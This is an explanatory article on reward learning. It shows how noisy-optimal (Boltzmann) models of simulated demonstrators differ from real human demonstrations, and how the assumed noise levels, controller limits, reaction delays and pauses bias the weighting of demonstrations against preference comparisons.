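# How real human demonstrations differ from simulated noisy-optimal ones, and how the difference biases reward learning

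## Simulated demonstrators and learners that use both demonstrations and preferences

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, commonly demonstrations and preferences. In a demonstration, the person carries out the task or steers a robot through it. In a preference, also called a comparison, the person picks the best of two or more courses of action. Some methods combine both kinds of evidence from the same person into one estimate of a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it meets what the person wants.

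Researchers often use a simulated person to test methods that learn from both demonstrations and preferences. The simulated person is a program that is given the reward function and acts on it almost optimally, with random errors. Real people's errors are more systematic. A method that assumes random errors will treat these systematic errors as part of what the person wants, and will also give the demonstrations the wrong weight relative to the preferences.

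### A robot, a rug and a goal

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the field with a robot that has to get past a rug. The room is a grid of squares. The robot's *state* is the square it occupies and anything else that matters at that moment, such as whether the rug is dirty. An *action* moves it to a neighbouring square. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a *policy* is a rule for picking an action in every state.

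The reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of three features: whether it goes over the rug, whether it dirties the rug, and whether it ends at the goal. In symbols, r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's feature totals and w lists the weights. The learner is given the features but not the weights.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inferring the reward is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a person steers a robot around a rug, the rug may be precious, or the way round may be no longer than the way across. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward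 never changes which policy is best. The ambiguity is harmful in states that the demonstrations never reached, where two reward functions that agree on all the data can still lead to different behaviour.

Preference learning estimates the same weights by asking the person to compare trajectories. In *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which questions to ask, a preference for trajectory A over trajectory B means that w · Φ(A) > w · Φ(B). Each answer therefore divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. In the rug example, suppose both trajectories end at the goal and only one crosses the rug. The answer rules out every reward function under which treading on the rug is good, but teaches the learner nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same detour rules out more, because the person also chose it over trajectories that don't reach the goal. As Bıyık, Losey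 and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a single answer between two options carries at most one bit of information, though giving one doesn't require operating a robot arm.

### The noisy-optimal model

Early work on the inverse problem took the demonstrator to be optimal. That is brittle. A person who clips the corner of the rug once, by accident, would rule out the correct reward function for good. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe how the field moved quickly to a softer assumption, with several groups arriving at the same formula for different reasons. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, or the noisy-optimal model:

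$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\xi'))}$$

Here C is the *choice set*, the options that the learner assumes the person had. The person can pick any of them, but the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward, at a rate set by the noise parameter β. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the behaviour carries no information about the reward. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. (Some papers use the inverse of β, so a larger number means more noise.) A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. This is one reason why methods such as *CRED* cap the length of the weight vector.

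Jeon and colleagues derive the noisy-optimal formula by assuming a person who settles for "good enough". Suppose we know only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. The noisy-optimal distribution is the most random one that fits this fact, and a wider margin gives a lower β. This is a reasonable argument for using the formula as a default, but a weaker one for treating it as a description of how people choose, because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, a person could follow the formula exactly only by estimating the value of every option perfectly.

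For a comparison, the choice set has two members and the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta_P \, (r(A) - r(B)))}$$

with β_P for the noise in preferences. At β_P = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when it leads by one unit of reward and 95% of the time when it leads by three. Mistakes therefore gather on the close calls. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives this as the property worth having, while granting that the model misses some nuances of human decisions.

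For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory that the person could have produced, and the noise parameter is β_D. Nobody shows the person this list. There are two ways to write the probability down. Jeon and colleagues treat the whole trajectory as one big choice, which is the formula above. Ghosal and colleagues object that this makes little sense when actions have random outcomes: on a slippery floor, a person can choose to step left but can't choose where the robot slides. They model the demonstration action by action instead,

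$$P(a \mid s, r) \propto \exp(\beta_D \, Q(s, a))$$

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and they multiply these probabilities along the trajectory.

Gleave and Toyer prove that the two versions coincide when every action has one certain outcome and Q is "soft", meaning that a smoothed maximum over the next actions replaces the strict maximum. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns from four types of feedback, instead uses the strict Q of a perfect planner. The demonstrator in that model errs now but expects to make no errors later, so its trajectory probabilities can differ from those given by the whole-trajectory formula even when every action has one certain outcome.

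### One belief from two sources

The learner's *belief* is a probability distribution over reward functions. Bayes' rule updates it: multiply the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescale so that the total is one. With demonstrations ξ₁, ξ₂, … and preference answers q₁, q₂, …, the result is

$$P(r \mid \text{all data}) \propto P(r) \prod_i P(\xi_i \mid r, \beta_D) \prod_j P(q_j \mid r, \beta_P)$$

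A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only two reward functions are possible, one on which the rug matters most and one on which speed does, and that the person has three trajectories to choose from. With β_D = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Trajectory | Reward if the rug matters | Probability | Reward if speed matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rug | 3 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.26 |
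| Across the rug | 1 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The person demonstrates the way around, which is about 3.25 times as likely if the rug matters as if it doesn't, so even odds become 3.25 to one. Then the person says they prefer "around" to "across". With β_P = 1, this answer has probability 0.88 if the rug matters and 0.27 if it doesn't, so the odds rise to between ten and eleven to one. Each piece of evidence adds about 1.2 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. That amount is the *weight* of the demonstration or the answer, and it depends on the β that the learner assumes for it. A higher β_D would have given the same detour more weight.

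The multiplication is valid only if each demonstration and each answer is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this means a demonstrator does not consider earlier demonstrations when giving a new one. That seems doubtful, since people who repeat a task, such as parking a car, probably draw on their earlier attempts.

Jeon and colleagues recognised that one formula, which they call *reward-rational choice*, covers both sources and many others. Applying it to any human behaviour requires the set of options the person chose from and a "grounding" that translates each option into a robot trajectory. Demonstrations and comparisons need no translation because their options are already trajectories. With an off switch, for example, switching the robot off translates to whatever the robot did up to that point followed by standing still, and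 leaving it on translates to whatever the robot was about to do. The noisy-optimal formula then applies as before, with a separate β for each signal.

The practical attraction is that nobody has to decide by hand how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. Baur and colleagues emphasize that the data and the probability models set this balance instead. But the balance still depends on which noise parameters and choice sets the modeler assumes, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved choice set may be wrong, which would make inference worse.

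### Stand-ins for a person

The most direct way to simulate a demonstrator is to sample actions from the noisy-optimal model itself. The researcher writes down a reward function, computes the value of each action under it, and picks actions at random with the probabilities the model gives. Ghosal and colleagues do this in gridworlds over a range of β. Baur and colleagues set β_D to 10 in their gridworlds and to 5 in larger tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and they draw the preference answers from the two-option formula with β_P = 5.

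For DemPref, a method that starts from demonstrations and refines the result with preferences, Bıyık and colleagues generated simulated demonstrations with an optimiser, which added no random noise. They tuned a set of reward weights by hand for each task, and a planner searched for the trajectory that scored highest on them. The planner used model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. The simulated preference answers still came from the noisy-optimal formula, so the same simulated person demonstrated without random errors but sometimes chose a lower-reward trajectory when asked for a preference.

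Large tasks with no convenient planner need a demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error on the true reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on ten tasks, including simulated walking robots and highway driving, and used the best performers as demonstrators. To imitate human error, they added random noise to the recorded states and actions, in proportion to how much each one normally varies. Training does leave an agent with quirks, but there is no reason to expect them to match a human demonstrator's.

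Researchers have good reasons to simulate demonstrators, the biggest being that they know the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues can therefore report regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function, and Bıyık and colleagues can measure how closely the learned weights align with the true ones. A human volunteer's true weights are unknown, so the experimenter has to ask instead whether the robot did what the volunteer wanted.

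Metz and colleagues give larger environments and reproducibility as their reasons for simulating. They used datasets of 10,000 segments, each up to 50 steps long, and built five such datasets to check that their results did not depend on one favorable sample. Collecting that much data from volunteers would be impractical, and the volunteers would not behave identically each time researchers wanted to compare algorithms.

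### When the same formula writes the data and reads it

In Baur and colleagues' main experiments, the simulated demonstrations come from the noisy-optimal formula, and the method interprets them with the same formula and the same β. The method should therefore succeed if the computation is sound and there is enough data. With all four types of feedback combined, the learned behaviour scored 100 in two of the three gridworlds and 95 in the other, on a scale where 100 matches training on the true reward. This is useful evidence about the algorithm, since approximate inference often fails for reasons unrelated to people, but it doesn't show that people produce demonstrations by the formula.

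In one experiment in the same paper, Baur and colleagues loosened the match by generating very noisy demonstrations, with β_D = 0.1, while the method still assumed β_D = 10. The combined score dropped from 100 to 38 in one gridworld and to 50 in another. The equivalent mismatch in the preferences lowered the score by only about a tenth. The demonstrations are therefore the weak point even when their errors are purely random, as they were here, since lowering β adds errors without making them systematic. The paper lists this gap among its limitations, noting that real feedback may contain systematic biases and leaving them to future work.

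Optimisers and trained agents avoid the exact match, but they still pursue the reward the experimenter wrote down and usually choose from the same actions as the learner. People do not reliably do either. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a comparison of trained agents with human operators on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. The human operators decided when the task was finished, an option the imitating program did not have. Its attempts all lasted exactly 200 steps, while some of the human ones ran longer. People may also sit idle while they think about their next move, which makes idleness look valuable if the demonstration is read literally.

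Methods ranked differently with human demonstrations than with artificial ones. Telling the learner which actions the demonstrator took, as well as which states resulted, helped on most of the tasks with artificial demonstrations and hurt with human ones. The best way to turn the comparison with the demonstrator into a training signal also changed. After training more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human data. They tested human demonstrations on two tasks, and their methods imitate behaviour without using preferences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the learners discussed here, but the warning against relying on artificial demonstrations for testing does.

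### Noise and systematic error

Random noise averages out with more data, but a *systematic error* does not, because it is in the same direction each time. We can use the rug example to quantify this.

A person who cares about the rug and behaves exactly as the noisy-optimal model predicts will still cross it occasionally. Each crossing is evidence against the correct reward function, but the detours provide stronger evidence for it overall. On average, the log-odds for the correct reward function grow by about 0.8 per demonstration. At that rate, ten demonstrations bring the odds to nearly 3,000 to one.

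Suppose the same person uses a joystick that pulls to one side, so that six demonstrations out of ten cross the rug. Each detour still adds 1.2 to the log-odds that the rug matters more than speed, but each crossing subtracts 1.8. The learner wrongly concludes that speed matters more, and extra data makes it more certain, with odds of about 500 to one after ten demonstrations and roughly 250,000 to one after twenty.

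Adjusting β does not fix this, because under the noisy-optimal model the option with the highest reward is also the most likely one for any β above zero. No such β describes a person who cares about the rug but mostly crosses it. After the same ten demonstrations, a learner that assumed β_D = 0.1 would still favour the wrong reward function, though by odds of only 1.6 to one, which is much less dangerous.

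Tuning the noise parameter β can partly compensate for some systematic errors in human behaviour, but not all. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases, including short-sighted planners, who give too little weight to later rewards, and optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β to the behaviour reduced the harm from short-sightedness. It made no difference for optimism, and the learner often did much worse than one that had the correct model of the bias.

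Four patterns matter most for human demonstrations. Hands and controllers limit what people can do, so even their best demonstration may fall short of what they intended. When outcomes are uncertain, many people accept a lower average reward for a safer result. People who know that a learner is watching may try to teach it, for example by exaggerating a movement to make its purpose clear. Skill also changes during a session, so the tenth demonstration may need a different β from the first.

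## How the assumed noise level divides weight between the two sources

β_D sets the weight of each demonstration and β_P sets the weight of each preference answer, so their ratio determines how many answers it takes to cancel one demonstration. When the demonstrations contain a systematic error, this ratio determines whether the preferences can correct it.

### Two routes

Suppose a robot can take a short route or a wide one, and the learner considers only two reward functions. Under reward A the short route is better by 1, and under reward B the wide route is better by 1. Reward A is correct, but the person's joystick makes tight turns difficult, so they always demonstrate the wide route. When asked which route is better, they pick the short one three times out of four.

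A noisy-optimal person would demonstrate the wide route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β_D)) under B and 1/(1 + exp(β_D)) under A. Dividing the first by the second gives exp(β_D), so each wide demonstration adds exactly β_D to the log-odds for B. In the same way, each answer for the short route subtracts β_P and each answer for the wide route adds β_P. Starting from even odds, n wide demonstrations, s answers for short and w answers for wide give

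$$\log \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = n\,\beta_D - (s - w)\,\beta_P$$

| Wide demonstrations | Answers, short to wide | β_D | β_P | Log-odds for B | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% in B (wrong) |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.4 | 80% in A (right) |
| 20 | 3 to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 88% in B (wrong) |

With both parameters at 1, three demonstrations outweigh a net two answers, and the learner favours the wrong reward function. Cutting β_D to 0.2 makes one answer worth five demonstrations, which reverses the result. But the joystick biases every demonstration in the same direction, so the effect accumulates. With the same answers and β_D still at 0.2, ten demonstrations bring the belief back to even, and twenty make the learner more confident in the wrong reward function than it was with three demonstrations and β_D at 1.

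More answers would help. If they keep splitting three to one, the learner with β_D = 0.2 still reaches the right conclusion as long as it gets fewer than five demonstrations for every two answers. With both parameters at 1, the limit is one demonstration for every two answers. Lowering β_D to 0.2 therefore raises the limit fivefold but doesn't remove it.

With larger choice sets, the weight of a demonstration also depends on the routes the person didn't take, though this effect is often small. In the rug example, lowering β_D from 1 to 0.2 reduces the weight of a detour from about 1.2 to about 0.26, a factor slightly smaller than the fivefold cut in β_D.

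### Where the exchange rate comes from

Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work mostly either left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed one value for every type of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also gives 1 as the implicit value in the common model of preferences. Using the same value for both sources assumes that people steer a robot arm as reliably as they pick the better of two videos.

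DemPref is an exception. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an early account of the method, assumes that preferences are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative, and it gives each source its own noise parameter. In the later version, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D, the parameter for demonstrations, to 0.02 and leave β_P, the one for preferences, at an implicit 1. On its face, a given difference in reward counts fifty times as much in an answer to a preference query as in a demonstration.

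The actual ratio of the weights is harder to determine. The update scores a demonstration by its total reward and leaves out the sum over alternative trajectories, but it scores an answer only by the difference in reward between two trajectories. Total rewards can be much larger than these differences, so 0.02 may be less severe than it looks.

Even at that setting, the number of demonstrations mattered. In a simulated reaching task with a Fetch robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues found that starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, though still better than starting from none. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce in this task, so the additional demonstrations concentrated the learner's belief further from the correct reward function. This is a small-scale example of the case in the third row of the table.

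With only one source, the learner can't work out β from the person's behaviour unless it knows the scale of the reward, because larger rewards and a larger β have the same effect on behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the goals of competing players, treats this ambiguity as a fundamental obstacle. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore calls for calibration, in which people act on a reward function the researcher already knows.

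Rescaling the reward changes β_D and β_P by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and can be estimated from the data if both sources depend on the same reward function. The transport economists Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada combined 255 observations of actual trips with 434 answers about hypothetical services in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. They assumed that travellers trade time against money the same way in both datasets, and added a scale parameter μ for the relative noise. A value below 1 would mean that the hypothetical answers were noisier. The estimate was 1.33, not reliably different from 1.

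The pooled estimate shows the exchange rate at work. The trips alone implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, and the answers alone implied about 400. Together they gave about 560. (All three figures rest on imprecise estimates.)

A scale parameter can reconcile two sources that imply the same preference with different amounts of noise, but not sources that imply opposite preferences. In the two-route example, no positive β_D makes a preference for the short route the best explanation of demonstrations that always take the wide one. Morikawa and colleagues found that real trips and survey answers implied different levels of basic appeal for trains and buses, so they estimated a separate constant for each source. For forecasts, they kept the constants from the real trips because they wanted to predict what people would do. Reward learning instead aims to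 infer what the person would like, and the joystick may have distorted what the person does.

### Too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues give the most thorough account of what happens when β̂, the value of β that the learner assumes, is wrong. They start with three propositions about a single source.

If a person picks an option worth Δ less than the best one, a learner that assumes β̂ gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂Δ) under the correct reward function. When Δ = 1, this limit is 37% for β̂ = 1 and below 1% for β̂ = 5. A learner that assumes too high a β̂ therefore treats an ordinary mistake as almost conclusive evidence against the correct reward function.

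β̂ also affects how confident the learner becomes. At β̂ = 0, the observed choice doesn't change the learner's belief, and as β̂ grows without limit, the belief narrows to only the reward functions that make that choice the best available. A high β̂ therefore makes the learner confident whether or not the person chose well.

According to the remaining proposition, if the person is optimal, the correct reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β̂, meaning that no candidate makes the observed choice more probable. Underestimating β would then make the learner somewhat less confident but would not mislead it.

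This is too strong as a general claim. The proof treats the probability of a choice as if it depended only on that choice's own reward, and drops the sum over the other options. Suppose there are twenty routes, and the true reward function gives one of them 1 point and the others nothing. A rival reward function gives that route 2 points, a different route 3, and the other eighteen nothing. An optimal person always takes the route that is best under the true function. At β̂ = 1, this choice has probability 0.13 under the true function and 0.16 under the rival, so each demonstration favors the rival, and ten favor it by about 14 to one. At β̂ = 3, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.05, so the learner correctly favors the true function.

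At the low setting, the number of alternatives misleads the learner. It expects a noisy person to often take one of the nineteen equally poor routes, and the rival explains a little better why the person didn't. Demonstrations are the source with a huge choice set, so they are the source that can mislead the learner in this way when β̂ is too low.

In practice the damage seems modest. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, each with its own reward. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions. They compared a default learner that always assumed β = 1 with one that knew the true β and one that first fitted β in a calibration phase, using five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default learner did much worse than the fitted one, which nearly matched the learner that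 knew the true β. When the person was more accurate than β = 1 implies, the default learner lost little reward.

However, it recovered the reward values themselves less accurately. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts in the reward, which can leave the resulting behaviour unchanged. The inaccuracy is harmless for a robot that stays on the same grid, but it could matter to anyone who reuses the learned reward function elsewhere.

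### When the errors are systematic

The same simulations included people with biases that no value of β describes. Besides the short-sighted planners and the optimists, they included pessimists, who underrated the chance of good outcomes, and people with an "extremal" bias, who judged a course of action by its most intense moment and neglected the rest. Each simulated person also chose with random noise, at β = 1, based on the distorted values.

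Fitting β helped with the extremal bias as well as with short-sightedness. For demonstrators with moderate levels of both biases, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted one, on a scale where 0 is optimal behaviour and 1 is no better than random. A learner that knew the exact form of the biases reached 0.05, but the difference between it and the fitted learner was well within the error bars.

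Much of this gain seems to come simply from trusting the demonstrations less. For short-sighted people, the default learner closed part of the gap with the fitted one when it assumed 0.5 instead of 1, and the gap widened when it assumed 5.

Ghosal and colleagues investigated why fitting β did not help when the demonstrator was optimistic. The best-fitting β varied widely between reward functions, so a calibrated value was of little use for a new task. With strong optimism, the noisy-optimal model also fitted the behaviour about equally badly under all the candidate reward functions, so the learner could not identify the right one. Very strong short-sightedness caused the same problem because the model fitted well under nearly every candidate.

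A second source of feedback should help when the demonstrator is optimistic. A person who misjudges what an action will lead to will plan a poor demonstration, but doesn't need to predict outcomes to compare two finished trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues make this point and suggest that a learner could use whichever type of feedback a bias doesn't affect. They didn't test the idea with optimistic people. If it holds, a lower β_D would be useful even where no β_D describes the demonstrator, because the learner would give more weight to the comparisons.

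### When a comparison tells the learner more

A demonstration is chosen from a much larger set of options than an answer to a comparison question, which suggests that it should carry more information. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by computing *expected information gain*, which measures how far a piece of feedback should move the learner's belief on average. They gave every type of feedback the same β and let the learner pick the most informative question of each type. Demonstrations were more informative at high β, as expected, but comparisons were more informative at low β.

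A toy problem explains the crossover. Some of its options are extreme, meaning that the person would love them under one reward function and hate them under another. A larger number are lukewarm and reveal little however the person feels. A careful demonstrator picks an extreme option, which reveals a lot about the reward. A noisy one picks almost at random and so usually lands on a lukewarm option. A comparison can put two extreme options side by side, so even a noisy answer is informative. But the learner may ask about an aspect of the reward that the person is indifferent to, and this becomes more likely as the number of aspects grows. In the plotted example, the more informative source changes sharply at around β = 1.

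This finding complicates the popular practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues support that order with a proof that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. They argue that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but the learner can choose better comparison questions if it already has some information about the reward.

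The theorem and the crossover are compatible. The theorem assumes the learner will collect both demonstrations and answers to questions, and compares only the order. It doesn't show that a demonstration is a better use of the person's time than another question. It also assumes the model of the demonstrator is right. If β_D were set too high, the learner would aim its questions at the region that bad demonstrations had made seem likely.

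### Choosing what to ask for

Some learners request whichever of the two kinds of feedback they expect to be more informative. A wrong β then harms both the learner's choice of feedback and its interpretation of the response.

Ghosal and colleagues separated the effect of β on choosing which feedback to request from its effect on interpreting the replies. They simulated a person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals, in which the person indicates when the robot should have halted. The default learner assumed 1 for everything. Giving it the correct values only for choosing requests was particularly important, because it then requested comparisons and avoided the nearly random demonstrations. Interpreting the replies with the default value was less of a problem, because that underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

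In a second test, the true β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals, while the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, which was the right choice, but it trusted them ten times too much. This time, how the learner interpreted the feedback did more harm than which feedback it requested. Whether a mis-set β does more harm to the choice of feedback or to learning from it therefore depends on which sources it makes look too reliable.

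They also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58, on the same kind of grid. Each person saw five reward functions and first gave five demonstrations for each, 25 in all, then five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by moving the marker six times a second and letting it keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit, and people saw a picture of both paths and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

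The learner fitted β to each person's behaviour on four reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth, repeating this for all five. Fitting β instead of using the default of 1 improved the results from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost optimally. Fitting helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001).

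The result with real human errors matches the simulations. The averages cover 35 trials from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate how well the finding would generalize to other people. Ghosal and colleagues also designed the study so that demonstrating was hard and comparing was easy. They show that fitting β helps under those conditions, but not how large the gap between the two sources is on an ordinary robot with an ordinary controller. They could fit β only because they had told participants what goal to pursue. A β calibrated this way can still be wrong if people err differently on the task that matters.

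### Does it still pay to err low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone without a good estimate of β to guess low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this advice for a method that learns from demonstrations alone. It tested every pairing of four true and four assumed values of β in gridworlds, with 30 repetitions. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, matching the assumed β to the true β became more important, but overall a slight underestimate still worked better than an overestimate.

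All of this evidence concerns one source at a time. When a learner has only demonstrations, lowering β_D hedges by moving it back towards its prior belief, which is usually spread evenly over the candidates. If the learner also has preference data, lowering β_D alone makes it rely more on that data, which may favour particular candidates just as strongly as the demonstrations did.

In a reversed version of the two-route example, A is still the correct reward function, but the person gives three good demonstrations of the short route and then favors the wide route three to one in their answers, perhaps because the videos make the short route look dangerous. With both parameters at 1, the learner assigns 73% probability to the correct reward function. Lowering β_D to the more cautious 0.2 makes it assign 80% to the wrong one.

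Lowering both parameters together is a hedge, the two-source version of erring low. In the original example, setting both to 0.2 reduces the learner's belief in the wrong reward function from 73% to 55%. The learner still favors the wrong function because the exchange rate between the sources hasn't changed, but it is close to undecided. Lowering β_D alone treats the comparisons as the better source, which needs separate evidence.

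Simulations by Baur and colleagues provide some evidence for one kind of setting. In the mismatch test described earlier, where their method underestimated how noisy the demonstrations were, the combined score fell to 38 and 50 in two gridworlds. The learner had just one demonstration in each, alongside 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. Preferences alone, with the correct β_P, scored 59 and 80. The scores vary considerably over the ten runs, but it looks as though the learner would have done better without the demonstration. One demonstration also counts as a long series of observations, one for each action, and an inflated β_D gives each of them too much weight.

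A lower β_D would plausibly have prevented that learner's failure, because the simulated preferences were good. The preferences were also good in the seven-person study, where the comparisons were easy by design. Both results support trusting demonstrations less when preferences are reliable, but neither tests a person whose answers to comparisons are also systematically wrong, as real people's sometimes are.

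A learner can also use different values of β_D for different aspects of a demonstration. For the person with the bad joystick, it would trust the demonstrations about where the robot should end up and discount them about how tightly it should turn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own noise parameter, with one set of values for a person's initial demonstrations and another for those they give after the robot points out features they had neglected. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for comparisons between language model outputs where a cognitive bias is likely to distort the person's answer.

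## Limits of the hand and the controller

Real controllers distort demonstrations in much the same way as the hypothetical joystick that made tight turns difficult, and so do people's own hands. Reaction time, muscles, the input device and often a network link come between what a person intends and what the robot receives, and much of the error they add is systematic.

### From intention to recorded motion

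People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. The action-by-action model pairs each recorded action with the state at that instant, although the person was responding to a slightly earlier one. Turns and stops therefore come late when the robot is moving, and the error is always in the direction of travel. In the seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues, the marker moved every sixth of a second, so it had usually moved again before anyone could respond to its last step.

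Accuracy also takes time. Fitts's law, a standard tool for comparing pointing devices, predicts the time MT that a person needs to reach a target of width W at distance A. *Comparing Controller-Free Pointing Techniques Across Depth for 2D Selection in Augmented Reality* (2026) gives it as

$$MT = a + b \log_2\left(\frac{A}{W} + 1\right)$$

The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits, and a and b are constants fitted to measured times. *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024) applies the law to people steering a real robot arm, where a 12-centimetre movement to a target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of 2.8 bits. How long such a movement takes depends heavily on the device. In *WristPP* (2026), participants managed 7.5 bits per second with a mouse, but the same people managed only about a third of that with a touchpad (2.6) or when pointing with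 a finger in mid-air (2.5).

The noisy-optimal model has no term for motor limits. It assumes that the probability of an error depends only on how much reward the error loses, but a person's hand errs more often when the target is small or the movement is fast. A careful person steering a robot through a narrow gap therefore slows down to avoid hitting the side. If the reward function has a feature for time, the learner will underestimate how much time matters to this person.

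The speed-accuracy trade-off is usually attributed to muscle noise, the random variation in force that grows as a muscle works harder. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) dispute the physiology in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*. They simulated a shin muscle with 200 motor units (each a nerve cell and the fibres it drives) and found that random firing and twitching could not account for most of the variation measured in experiments, or for its growth with force. They attribute the rest to how the nervous system controls movement, partly because visual feedback changes how much force varies. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* uses a simulated body and recordings of monkeys' brains to make a compatible argument that part of the trade-off comes from variation in the plan for a movement, not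 just in its execution.

If the noise depends on the plan and the feedback rather than being a fixed property of someone's muscles, a researcher who measures β_D on one task and reuses it on the next may have the wrong value.

Controllers also limit what people can demonstrate, because many robot arms have six or seven joints while many joysticks have two axes. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, used a joystick that moves the arm along one axis at a time, so the person has to switch modes to use another axis. Even a highly skilled person has to make a diagonal reach as a series of single-axis movements.

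Delay makes paths longer. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added a network delay to a surgical robot while operators moved pegs on a board. When the delay rose from 5 to 900 milliseconds, the instrument's path grew from 124 to 255 centimetres and the share of the task completed fell from 100% to 36%. The instrument's average speed hardly changed, so the extra time went into extra movement. Small delays seem to do little harm. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* found no significant difference between delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds for remote drivers, and cites earlier studies in which driving got clearly worse at around 250 to 300 milliseconds.

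Finally, people stop to think. Suppose a learner records ten actions a second and compares two reward functions, one on which standing still is 0.1 worse than moving and one on which the two are equal. At β_D = 1, a two-second pause raises the log-odds of the second function by about 1.0, which is nearly as much evidence as a whole detour around the rug gave about the rug. Each step spent moving lowers those log-odds by almost as much as a step spent still raises them. If a person is still for 40% of the time, the pauses cancel about 70% of the evidence from moving that they want to finish sooner.

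### The same people with different controllers

That 40% comes from the cleanest comparison of a hand with a controller, since earlier comparisons had changed the tool along with the controller. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen people, from novices to eye surgeons, to touch five targets inside a simulated eye. They did four main trials holding the instrument and four using an input device to control a robot that held the same instrument. They also did one trial each way wearing motion-tracking gloves.

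In the main trials, everyone reached all five targets both by hand and through the robot, without injuring the retina. But by the fourth attempt the task still took 111 seconds through the robot against 37 by hand, and 58 separate movements instead of about 17, though both gaps were still shrinking with practice. Part of the cause was the robot's top speed of 1.5 degrees per second, when the participants' hands had peaked at about 14. The controls also contributed, because one button switched between aiming the instrument and pushing it in, so nobody could do both at once. Five targets should need five to ten presses, but participants made 29. They gave no command 40% of the time, though Hoxha and colleagues can't say how much of this was thinking and how much was looking or repositioning the hand.

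A learner whose features cover only whether the robot touched the targets and avoided damaging the retina would infer the same reward from both sets of demonstrations. If it had features for speed or smoothness, it would infer a different reward from each set, as if they came from two people with different preferences.

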